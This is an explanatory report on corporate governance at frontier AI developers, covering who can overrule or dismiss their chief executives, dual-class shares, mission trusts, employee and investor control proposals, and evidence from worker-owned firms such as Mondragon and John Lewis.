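# Governance structures that constrain executive control at AI developers

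## How a company's chief executive can be overruled

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Outside China, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. At each of them, a few executives and founders decide which models to build, when a model is safe enough to release and how many billions to spend on the next one. Corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who in a company may make such decisions and who may reverse them. A chief executive or founder group has executive control when nobody else can in practice block or reverse their major decisions.

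People who want to limit executives' power at AI developers have proposed giving employees control of the board, capping pay or profits, and letting trustees with no financial stake choose the directors. All of these proposals rely on ordinary company law.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders own a company. They elect its directors and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter, the company's founding document. The directors form the board, which chooses the chief executive, sets the chief executive's pay and approves the largest commitments. The chief executive hires everyone else and runs the business day to day.

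Under the usual rules, shareholders cannot directly replace a chief executive. If most of them wanted a new one, they would have to elect new directors, who could then dismiss the current one. Employees, customers and the public have no formal role. In explaining its own unusual structure, Anthropic points out that only shareholders may elect, remove or sue directors, and that directors often take part of their pay in shares. It argues that this does little harm where the people affected can bargain for themselves, as customers and suppliers can. But it sees a problem when a company's activities harm people who have no contract with it, and it expects AI to cause such harms on a very large scale. If that is right, shareholders are poorly placed to restrain an AI company's leaders on the public's behalf, though it is unclear who would do it better.

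Dismissing a chief executive takes one majority vote at one board meeting. Many boards that could do it, and perhaps should, never do.

A board's ability to overrule a chief executive depends partly on what its directors know. Directors meet a handful of times a year and see mostly what management has prepared for them. The OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 complained that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, as Stokel-Walker recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Those directors had also worried about how little they knew of his private investments. A new board promised to fix that, but according to Mint's *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line*, the problem never went away. The article reports that Altman recently asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he is one of the largest investors.

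Directors may also depend on the chief executive they supervise, or be too close to that person. Daniela Amodei, who chairs Anthropic's board, is the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. At OpenAI, many directors of the controlling nonprofit also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

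Whatever the charter provides, a board can also find it hard to dismiss a chief executive because it fears that researchers will follow the executive out and investors will withhold the next round of funding. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman and used it, but he was back within a week. TIME reported in 2024 that he returned after Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, had put pressure on the board.

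### Votes and money

A share can carry voting rights, which are a say in decisions, and economic rights, which are a claim on profits. In the simplest company, each share carries both, with one vote per share, but a company can separate them.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 20 of them, or 2%, and each of those has 50 votes. Outside investors own the other 980, with one vote each. The founder then has 1,000 of the 1,980 votes, or 50.5%, and wins every vote that requires only a simple majority. If the company pays out $100 million in profit, the founder receives $2 million and the investors receive $98 million. They share losses in the same proportion.

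If a founder's shares have *k* votes each and everyone else's have one, the founder needs more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the shares to hold a majority of the votes. That is about 9.1% with ten votes per share, a common arrangement, and just under 2% with 50.

This kind of control weakens as a company raises money by selling shares. If the company in the example sells another 1,000 ordinary shares to pay for computers, the founder's portion of the vote falls from 50.5% to about 34%. This is a real concern for frontier AI developers, which need huge amounts of capital. Anthropic avoids it with a single share, jointly controlled by its seven co-founders, that has no claim on profits and holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote however many shares the company issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that a co-founder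 could give away 98% of their own shares and still keep a say over that 50.1% vote, which is nearly the same position as that of the founder in the example, who owns 2% of the company.

SpaceX uses the more familiar shares with ten votes each. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk held 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity, while Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share of the votes at 85.1%. Either figure is far above a majority.

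Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose figures Lichtenberg cites, found that 41% of American companies going public in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. He also found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This helps explain why investors accept shares with weak voting rights. But the higher returns are poor evidence that founder control causes good results, because the founders of the most sought-after companies are the ones who can insist on it. Stock returns also don't measure harm to people outside the company.

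*Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that even an investor who believes Musk, at 54, is the best possible leader for SpaceX may have no grounds for confidence in him at 74 or 84. If he dies or loses his faculties, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever manages the trusts that hold his shares.

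### Four kinds of restraint

There are four main ways to restrain an executive:

1. choosing and removing the directors;
2. a veto over named decisions;
3. limits on pay or profit;
4. the threat of staff to speak out or leave.

How far any of these structures constrains a chief executive depends on who can enforce it, who can amend it and what it costs to use. A rule is only a statement of intent if the chief executive alone can enforce it or if the chief executive can rewrite it. A right is worth little more if using it would bankrupt the company.

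**Choosing directors** is the broadest way to overrule a chief executive, because a board can reverse almost anything an executive does. Whoever holds this right enforces it by voting, and a court will normally uphold the result. But the right gives only indirect control over the executive. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four of the company's seven directors. Even so, a company spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023, for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President". NDTV Profit, in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, reads the 2026 prospectus the same way. To remove either executive, the trustees would have to elect directors willing to do it.

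*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) identifies who can enforce the trust agreement if the trustees neglect their duties. The company, the founders' vehicle and the voting trustees all have enforcement rights. Outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a full year beforehand and continue to hold them throughout the lawsuit. Very few investors in a company of Anthropic's size are likely to meet this requirement.

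Amending a company's charter usually requires a proposal from the board and a vote of the shareholders, so a founder with most of the votes can block any amendment and, with the board's support, pass one. Replacing directors costs little money but causes a great deal of upheaval, so it suits a lasting loss of confidence better than a dispute over one product.

A veto is narrower and quicker. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that this authority appears in a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, which ought to give a public official grounds to object if the company ignored the committee. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no such backing because it is an internal policy, which the company can rewrite. Under that policy, the chief executive and a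 designated officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. They need approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same dangers anyway.

At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates ordinarily makes the release decision, and the release goes ahead unless the committee notices a problem in time and steps in. Stepping in can be expensive because it delays the release. Sharma suggests that, before each launch, the finance chief work out which computing bills would continue during a 90-day pause, what the company would owe customers, and how the pause would affect cash and pay. If a pause would cause a financial crisis, the veto is mostly nominal. Sharma also suggests specifying the consequences for a manager who goes ahead despite a veto.

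**Limits on pay or profit** might make a reckless decision less tempting, but they do not give anyone the power to stop one. A pay ratio cap limits the highest pay in a firm to a fixed multiple of the lowest or average pay. A profit cap limits the total return that an investor or employee may receive from a stake. Altman runs OpenAI but holds no direct equity in it, so he has no direct stake for a profit cap to limit.

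The people constrained by such limits can also press for their removal. OpenAI originally capped Microsoft's return at 100 times its first investment. Investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on condition that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without caps, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. The investors had no formal power to amend the cap, but OpenAI needed their money. It adopted the more conventional structure in October 2025.

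Staff can constrain a chief executive by **threatening to speak out or leave**. No charter grants this power, so no board can repeal it. A company can deter employees from using it, though, with confidentiality terms or with shares that they forfeit if they leave early. Employees have to carry out the threat themselves and bear any losses. One resignation rarely stops anything, but several hundred at once can stop a company that depends on its researchers' skill. Staff can use the threat against anyone they oppose, including the board, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

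### What employees get from each form of ownership

The term "employee ownership" covers any arrangement in which employees hold shares, directly or through a trust, with or without control of the board. The table lists three such arrangements and two legal forms often mentioned with them.

| Form | What it is | Control for employees | Money for employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker cooperative | A firm that its workers own, with one vote per member whatever each has invested | Yes: the members elect the board | Yes |
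| Employee share plan | A scheme through which a company grants or sells shares, or options to buy them, to its staff | Usually very little | Yes |
| Employee ownership trust | A trust that holds shares on behalf of the whole staff | Only if employees choose the trustees or can instruct them | Yes, often as a yearly bonus |
| Codetermination | A legal right of employees to elect some of the directors | Partial | No |
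| Public benefit corporation | A for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose | No | No |

The gap between a shareholder's profits and votes is easiest to see in an employee share plan. If employees at the company whose founder owns 2% held 300 of the 980 outside shares, they would receive 30% of the profits, fifteen times the founder's share, but have only 15% of the votes. Even if they always voted together, they might never elect a director. Anthropic has created an employee share of the opposite kind, which carries a vote on certain limited matters but no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

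In an employee ownership trust, the trustees vote the shares. If management picks the trustees, the staff may own the entire company and still be unable to remove its chief executive. Codetermination can give employees more power than this, even if they own no shares. In German companies with more than 2,000 workers, employees elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the top managers. The shareholders' side still has the advantage because it can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties.

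OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but their directors decide how to weigh profit against purpose. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel at the time, told TIME that the form was "a flexibility, not a mandate" and that he knew of no way for the public to sue over it. Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, allows such a suit only from shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The status gives some legal protection to directors who put safety ahead of profit, but it does not help anyone force them to do so.

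### Who can remove the chief executive today

At four of the five developers, someone else has the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. The exception is SpaceX. Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows* reports that, according to the company's filing, only the holders of its ten-vote shares, and not the board, can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Musk controls those votes.

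Meta's board can dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, but he held about 61% of the votes in 2025 and could replace any director who tried. Other shareholders can raise complaints but can't force the company to act on them. For years Meta resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

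Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its chief executive has a boss, who answers to Alphabet's board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can decide who is elected to that board if they vote together.

| Developer | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who chooses those people | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of the company | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director | November 2026 |
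| Anthropic | The board of the company | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four directors; shareholders for the other three, with 50.1% of the vote in the co-founders' hands | November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management, under Alphabet's board | Alphabet's shareholders; Page and Brin together had just over half of the votes | 2025 |
| Meta | The board of the company | Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes | 2025 |
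| xAI, within SpaceX | Holders of SpaceX's ten-vote shares | Nobody: Musk controls those votes himself | May 2026 filing |

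## Four views on who should restrain an AI developer's leaders

People who write about AI governance disagree about who should have the power to overrule a developer's chief executive. They propose employees, guardians or founders committed to the company's purpose, investors, and the state. Few writers support any one of these without reservation.

### Employees

The case for giving employees formal power has four premises:

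1. The people who build AI systems see dangers before regulators, lawmakers or the public can.
2. They are so hard to replace that a company cannot afford to lose many of them.
3. They have to live with the company's decisions.
4. Without formal rights, they can object only by protesting, leaking or resigning.

The conclusion is that employees should have a part in major decisions that executives cannot take away from them.

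The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, argues from what employees know. A car has a settled use, so a regulator can study it and require seat belts. AI developers, by contrast, keep changing what their systems can do and what they are for, and outsiders find out late. Ferreras expects regulators in this position either to stifle useful work or to end up serving the companies they regulate. If so, the company itself has to weigh the risks each time it makes a decision, and the people who understand the system have to take part.

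Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's essay from early 2025, gives some numbers to support the claim that researchers are hard to replace. One technologist had told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Standout researchers earned $5 million or more a year. The author also thinks that researchers have less ego at stake than their leaders and less reason to put the share price first. Researchers' leverage will shrink as AI takes over more of the research, so employees who want to turn it into lasting rights may need to act soon.

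The premise that people should have a say in the company decisions they live with is much older than AI. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that if democracy is the right way to govern a state, it is also the right way to govern a firm, because both make decisions that their members have to obey. One objection is that employees can quit, but Dahl answered that leaving a job can be as hard as leaving a town, and nobody thinks towns can do without elections because residents can move away. His answer is stronger for the contractors who label data than for star researchers, who can choose among several rivals' offers. His argument is also about who is entitled to run a workplace, and it doesn't show that employees would protect anyone else. If living with the consequences of a decision entitles people to a vote on it, the public has a claim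 too.

Researchers already have a lot of informal influence, but the Brookings essay concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, because leaders control the budgets. Some researchers have resigned after finding that they could not change their company's direction, and others took their places. The essay suggests that employees elect one director and set up works councils, elected bodies that advise executives.

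In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein go further, recommending committees of workers with a say over decisions that management now makes alone. They also point to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021, and expect those employees to gain control of the board eventually.

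Ferreras would add a second chamber to the company. The existing board would still represent those who invest capital, and a new body would represent those who invest their labour. The two would choose the top management together, and either could veto a major strategic decision. Shareholders would lose the tie-breaking vote they have in large German companies. Ferreras compares a company that shareholders govern alone to a Britain with a House of Lords and no House of Commons.

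Employees can form a union without changing the company's charter. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* (Andrias, 2026) notes that Hollywood's writers and actors used strikes and bargaining to win rules on how studios could use AI. But American law requires employers to bargain with only their own employees, and AI developers rely on long chains of contractors, data labellers and cloud workers.

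Very little has been written about employee control of AI developers in particular, and the works above, all short, make up much of it. None explains how an employee-controlled company would pay for its computers or divide votes between a star researcher and a tester. Full employee control with one vote per member has hardly any advocates. Ferreras says worker cooperatives already offer a suitable legal form, but sets them aside for now because converting a corporation into one would be so disruptive.

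It is also unclear whether employees would be more careful than their bosses. Schneider, Siddarth and Stein concede that nobody can rely on employees to act in the public interest, particularly when a small elite among them stands to make a great deal of money. A reader of *Unions for AI safety*, a post on an effective altruism forum, raised the same doubt. The reply was that the right question is whether a company is more cautious when its management has to bargain with a union than when management decides alone.

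That reply is right about some decisions, such as releases, because a release that needs both sides' consent happens only when the more reluctant side agrees. But if employees could also veto a pause that would lower the value of their shares, the company might become less cautious. The effect of an employee veto therefore depends on which decisions it covers, and existing proposals are vague about that.

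### Guardians and founders

A mission guardian is a person or body that has power over a company's board, exists to protect the company's purpose and does not answer to investors in the ordinary way. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the nonprofit that controls OpenAI are both mission guardians.

Fried and Reiter (2026) criticize guardians in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, but they set out the case for them clearly. The argument is that a company should serve society as well as its shareholders, employees and suppliers, and that directors whom investors appoint will not reliably do this. Guardians who answer only to themselves can represent society instead, so they should have the power to override investors.

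*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) quotes statements from the two companies that follow the same reasoning. Anthropic wanted a structure that would give its directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. In its charter, OpenAI declares a primary duty to humanity and promises to minimise "conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders" that could compromise it. OpenAI thus saw its employees as a possible source of such conflicts, and people who want to give employees the power to restrain executives have to explain why it was wrong.

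Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, distinguishes two ways a company's leaders can harm the public. They may release a dangerous product because they profit from it, or they may honestly misjudge the danger. Guardians with no financial stake have less reason to release a dangerous product. But they may be worse at judging danger than founders, who have often spent years on the technology and know it better than any outside director. The founders' advantage is largest when the technology is new and complicated.

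The best argument for leaving power with founders who care about the company's purpose is that they may understand its technology better than anyone appointed to restrain them. Weiss imagines an AI system that controls nuclear missiles. Anyone can see how terrible a failure would be, but it is hard to judge whether the system will fail, and its builders are best placed to do that. An AI that picks songs is easy to understand, but its effects on culture are not, and someone with a background in policy might judge them better than its builders. With frontier models, both the system and its effects are hard to understand. A guardian who distrusts the founders may also block a product that they correctly believe is safe.

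Relying on founders is a problem because they are usually the executives who need to be restrained. They may have large shareholdings and reputations that depend on the company's success. If they also hold the controlling vote, nobody can correct them when they are wrong or when their priorities change.

Guardians have a different weakness. Their legal powers may be worth little if the company depends on others for money, computers or staff. Weiss uses an example to show that even a guardian who wants only what is best for society will sometimes give in to them. A company is working on its first product, and a safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10 but make it somewhat less profitable. The company's investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless the company releases the product at once, without the feature. If the company closes, the value to society is zero.

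| Value without the feature | Value with it | Guardian's choice if funding is secure | Guardian's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release (5) | No release (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

In the last row, the guardian gives in because a somewhat useful product is better than none. The example assumes the investor would carry out the threat, but the investor would also lose money if the company closed. An investor who expected the guardian to refuse might pay for the feature after all. A guardian known for stubbornness could therefore do better than Weiss's perfectly reasonable one.

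Supporters of guardians can point to a long record in Europe. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, report that companies controlled by nonprofit foundations, which are common in Denmark, generally perform about as well financially as comparable companies, often with less risk and more stability. There is less evidence on their social effects, but it is also fairly favourable.

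Fried and Reiter doubt that this record tells us much about AI. The foundation behind the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk pays for medical research out of the company's profits, so, like other shareholders, it wants the company to make money. OpenAI's nonprofit may have to stop the company from making money, which is a good reason not to expect its guardians' job to be as easy as that of Novo Nordisk's. Still, the Danish record shows that a board can run a company competently without investors' supervision.

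Those who restrain a developer's leaders also need information. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, observed that OpenAI's board depended on internal safety groups for warnings about dangerous models, but the company's leadership appointed the members of the group that decided which warnings to pass on. Caputo would protect such groups the way US law protects the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and whose funding does not depend on Congress. The board would approve appointments to the safety groups, the chief executive could not freely dismiss their members, and a separate fund would pay for their work. Caputo still thinks outside regulation would be necessary.

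Weiss judges these structures "very fragile" overall. They work best at companies with famous founders, who can dictate terms to investors, and their drawbacks may outweigh their benefits at an ordinary start-up. This is a reason for governments not to require them at every company, but it is a weaker objection to their use at a handful of frontier developers, most of which had unusual bargaining power from the start.

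### Investors

Most critics expect guardians to do too little. Fried and Reiter, who are at Harvard Law School, argue that they may also do too much. Their case for letting investors dismiss guardians comes down to four premises:

1. A purpose such as benefiting humanity is so open-ended that a company cannot design incentives for guardians to pursue it well.
2. Investors cannot replace fully independent guardians who use their power badly.
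3. Such guardians can cost investors billions and set back their own cause at the same time.
4. If dismissing guardians takes a large majority of shareholders, investors are unlikely to do it when humanity really is in danger.

Investors should therefore be able to remove guardians, but only by a large majority. Anthropic has such a rule, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They expect it to work mainly as a deterrent, because guardians who know investors can remove them will avoid decisions that almost all investors would consider unreasonable.

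The evidence that guardians do too much is thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose purpose sharply conflicts with profit. They conclude that the guardians at two of these companies, OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, endangered or harmed investors and defeated their own aims. But Ben & Jerry's had gone about two decades without an open conflict, and two cases are too few to establish how often such arrangements fail. Fried has also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

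The fourth premise is the hardest to accept. Fried and Reiter argue that most investors would not object to guardians who were averting a real catastrophe, and that any who did would fear public criticism or government intervention. But in difficult cases nobody knows beforehand whether the danger is real. A guardian is most useful when investors think a risk is small and the guardian thinks it is large, which is also when investors are most likely to call the guardian unreasonable.

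Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they say they do not know whether guardians whom investors cannot remove are good for society. They are more persuasive when they predict that few companies will choose such guardians again, after what happened at the two that had them. If they are right, new companies may accept only guardians whom investors can remove.

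### The law

Some writers think none of these groups will restrain an AI developer for long. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes its title from a theory of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In that theory, a bidder offers a high price for a listed company because it plans to drop the company's costly social commitments. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who value the commitments sell. Directors foresee this and drop the commitments themselves to keep bidders away.

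OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against such pressure by giving shareholders less power. The chapter's central argument is that they still faced pressure for profit, from people who were even harder to resist. A young company has little cash, so it pays scarce researchers and suppliers of computing power partly in shares. Like any shareholder, they then want the share price to rise. But ordinary shareholders can only vote or sell, while researchers can quit and cloud companies can cut off computing power. The chapter calls these people and companies "superstakeholders".

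This is a serious problem for anyone who wants employees to restrain executives, because it applies even though researchers are powerful and hard to replace. They may lack the motive to use that power. An employee on a fixed salary has reason to prefer a cautious company that will still exist in ten years, but one with shares gains if a gamble pays off, and a skilled AI researcher can easily find another job if it fails. The sums are large. When OpenAI's employees sold shares in February 2024, the price valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year.

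The chapter presents its account of why OpenAI's employees defended Altman in 2023 as speculation. The employees' financial interest in the outcome does not prove that money drove their decision, but it is a reason not to assume that employees would vote for caution.

The chapter considers two ways to change these incentives. A company could grant employees more shares if it met safety targets, but somebody would have to measure safety, and the worst dangers might appear long after the usual three-year period for such awards. It could also borrow money that it wouldn't have to repay if it kept to its social purpose, and use the cash to pay people who would otherwise want shares, but few investors would lend on those terms. The chapter ends by advising citizens who think AI is a serious threat not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

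Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion from how companies compete. Matteo Gatti sets out the argument in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. When the possible profits are enormous, a company will put profit first unless its rules firmly prevent it. Even then, a rival without such rules can hire the company's staff and use what they know, as Microsoft was ready to do with Altman's team in 2023. A company that really did give up profit would also raise less money than rivals that stayed vague about whether they would.

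Tallarita's last premise is that corporate control is meant to give someone the right to decide what to do with a company's assets when something unforeseen happens. That right is useless if the asset is an AI system that nobody can switch off. He therefore wants legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation, and says that corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). He still sees a use for corporate governance in the meantime, and recommends that AI companies appoint directors with more varied views than usual.

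A regulator could not switch off an uncontrollable system either, so the possibility of such a system is a reason to act early, whoever acts. The better argument for law is that it can bind every company in a country at once, so a cautious company does not lose its researchers and investors to a reckless one.

Law has weaknesses too, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein list several. Regulators know less than the companies and may come to serve them, developers can move research abroad, and governments in an arms race may want dangerous systems for themselves. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, defends outside regulation of how companies use AI but warns against letting corporations undermine it.

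McDonnell and Rozenshtein take a position between relying on guardians and relying on law. They would have governments reward companies for adopting stronger internal controls, through incentives such as lighter regulation or preference in public contracts. At the extreme, a government could allow only companies with an approved structure to develop AI. Regulators could also require companies to have a few directors chosen by the government, employees or AI safety organisations. These measures would reduce the advantage of rivals without such controls. The approach makes sense only if the approved structures work, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry that a structure that merely looked safe would lead governments to supervise less than they should.

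### The disputed questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much innovation to give up for safety, but much of it is about six questions that evidence could help answer.

1. **Does worker control restrain executives?** Ferreras's second chamber would achieve little if its members usually deferred to management. Worker-owned companies and companies with worker directors can show whether employees overrule executives on strategy, or only on matters such as pay and redundancies.

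2. **Do caps on pay and profit survive a competitive market for talent?** Employees with capped shares would have less to gain from a reckless decision, which would weaken the Harvard chapter's objection to giving them power. But Weiss expects them to prefer a rival's uncapped shares or to demand higher salaries.

3. **Can a company raise enough capital if its investors have little control?** McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that investors offered OpenAI more than it asked for in 2024, while a nonprofit still controlled it. Those investors also made their money conditional on a change of structure, so the episode supports Tallarita's doubts as well.

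4. **Do guardians hold firm when it is expensive to do so?** Weiss expects many to give in, while Fried and Reiter fear that some will fight and do damage. A guardian who has never had to refuse anything valuable is not evidence for either side.

5. **How do employees use the power they have?** The Brookings essay treats the return of Altman in 2023 as proof of researchers' strength, and the Harvard chapter treats it as proof that this strength serves profit. The most informative cases are those in which caution would have cost employees money.

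6. **Can one company bind itself alone?** Fried and Reiter expect unrestrained companies to seize any profitable project that a restrained one gives up, in which case the public gains little from the restraint. People who favour internal controls need rivals to adopt them too, or need the controls to be cheap enough that a company can keep them and still compete. A union that covered several developers might help, since it could ask for the same limits at all of them.

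## Do worker-owned firms restrain their executives?

Very little research measures how much power executives have in worker-owned firms. Economists have studied these firms for decades, but mostly to find out whether they are productive, pay well and survive. Company records contain wages and output, but not the plans a chief executive dropped because the members would have objected. Good pay also doesn't show that workers can restrain the chief executive, since a firm can treat its workers generously even when nobody can stop the person running it.

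The limited evidence comes from the rules of a few well-known firms, the rare occasions when workers have used those rules, and laws that put worker directors on the boards of ordinary companies.

### Mondragon's managers answer to two sets of people

Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in the Basque Country of northern Spain, is the best-known example of worker control on an industrial scale. It began with a single cooperative in 1956 and had more than 200 companies and 70,000 workers by 2006. That year, *Corporate Governance and the Mondragón Cooperatives*, by Surroca, García-Cestona and Santamaria, examined how the group supervises its managers.

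Each cooperative is a separate firm with its own institutions:

1. The general assembly consists of all the worker members, who have one vote each. It elects the governing council and decides fundamental matters, such as whether the cooperative should belong to the group.
2. The governing council does the job of a board of directors. It appoints the manager and can replace them.
3. The manager runs the business from day to day.
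4. The vigilance committee follows the manager's decisions and results on the members' behalf, and reports to the assembly.
5. The social council, which members elect by department, advises on matters such as pay, safety and working conditions. It cannot overrule anyone.

So far this is an ordinary company with workers in place of shareholders. Mondragon is unusual because the wider group helps choose the manager.

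Until 1991 the main link between the cooperatives was a bank, Caja Laboral, which lent to them and monitored them. The bank was poorly placed to discipline them because some of the cooperatives had founded it and it had set up many of the others. In 1991 the group created a central corporation to take over the oversight. The corporation's highest body is a congress of delegates from the cooperatives. A standing committee of the congress appoints vice-presidents, who each run a division. The vice-president proposes a chief executive for each subgroup of cooperatives in the same line of business, and a council of that subgroup approves the choice. The subgroup's chief executive then nominates the manager of each cooperative. A general council writes the strategy for the whole group.

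A cooperative's members monitor its manager through the vigilance committee, and the governing council can act on what it learns. The group monitors the manager through an annual management plan with targets the manager has to meet. If the results fall short, the subgroup's board can recommend that the governing council replace the manager. A central fund rewards cooperatives that follow the group's strategy, while those that ignore it risk penalties and, as a last resort, expulsion.

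Surroca and colleagues think members would control a manager badly without any of this, because different members want different things. Shareholders mostly agree that they want their shares to rise in value, so they can tell whether a chief executive is delivering. Members of a cooperative may want higher pay, shorter hours, a lighter workload or a secure job, and a manager who fails at one of these can claim to have been pursuing another. Surroca and colleagues expect this to give managers more freedom than they would have in an ordinary company. The annual plan takes away some of that freedom by giving everyone the same targets to check.

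An employee-controlled AI developer would face the same difficulty, and it would probably be worse because safety is harder to measure than hours or pay. It would also have no group of sister companies above it to set the targets.

The drawback of Mondragon's solution is that other managers do much of the supervising. Subgroup executives choose which information from the cooperatives reaches the centre, and the centre sends back a strategy. Nearly all managers have worked in the cooperatives for many years, and the group's leaders decide their promotions. Managers therefore have more reason to please those leaders than to please the members.

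Critics have long argued that managers at Mondragon dominate the people who formally employ them. The anthropologist Sharryn Kasmir made the best-known version of this case in *The Myth of Mondragón* (1996), after fieldwork in the town. She found that manual workers in a cooperative felt little more involved in running it than workers at a nearby conventional factory felt in running theirs.

Surroca and colleagues are much more favourable, and credit the supervision system with a large part of Mondragon's success. But they had help from the group's top managers, and they do not report how many managers governing councils have dismissed or how often councils have refused the group's nominee. Without these numbers, it is hard to tell whether members restrain their managers or mostly approve what the group has already decided. Surroca and colleagues also doubt that the system would work as well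 if the whole group were losing money, because managers' promotion and part of their pay depend on growth.

Members have one blunt power over the centre, which is that they can vote to take their cooperative out of the group. In December 2022 the members of two of the largest cooperatives, Ulma and Orona, voted to leave. Their own leaders had proposed it, so the votes are evidence that the group can't keep a cooperative against its will, but not that members overrule their managers.

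### The confidence vote at John Lewis

Employees of the John Lewis Partnership, a British retailer that runs department stores and the Waitrose supermarkets, have voted publicly on a sitting leader. A trust holds the company's shares for the benefit of the staff, called partners. The chairman heads the board and is also the senior executive.

John Lewis Partnership's *How We Share Power* sets out the rules as they stood in 2022. An elected Partnership Council can dismiss the chairman, selects some of the directors, and elects three trustees to protect the company's constitution. The chairman, however, appoints the next chairman and the deputy chairman, and sits with the deputy and the three trustees on the board of the trust company. The council can change the constitution only if the chairman agrees.

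Employees can dismiss a leader but cannot choose the replacement. This is roughly the reverse of the arrangement for Anthropic's trustees, who choose directors but cannot themselves dismiss the chief executive.

In early 2023 the chairman, Sharon White, was in trouble. The company had lost £234 million in a year and cancelled the staff bonus for only the second time since the scheme began in 1953, according to Raconteur. In a staff survey that March, 85% of respondents were not confident that the company could deliver its strategy. White was also considering selling a minority stake to raise £1 billion to £2 billion, which would have ended full employee ownership.

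On 10 May the council voted on two motions, which Personnel Today had described beforehand. It voted against White on whether it had confidence in the partnership's progress under her over the past year, but for her on whether it supported her to take the business forward.

It is unclear how close the votes were because John Lewis did not publish the totals. Retail Gazette's *John Lewis boss bruised as she narrowly survives crunch vote* (2023) called White's win narrow. The council had 58 elected voting members, according to The Telegraph's *Dame Sharon White loses crunch John Lewis staff vote* (2023), and The Grocer reported that 55 took part. White's predecessor, Charlie Mayfield, had won two similar votes, with the support of just under two-thirds of the council in one and more than three-quarters in the other, according to Retail Gazette's *John Lewis employee council holds secret vote*.

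Losing both motions would not have removed White. The council votes on the chairman's leadership twice a year, but the result does not affect whether the leaders keep their jobs (The Grocer, 2023). To dismiss her, the council would have needed a separate resolution on the constitution.

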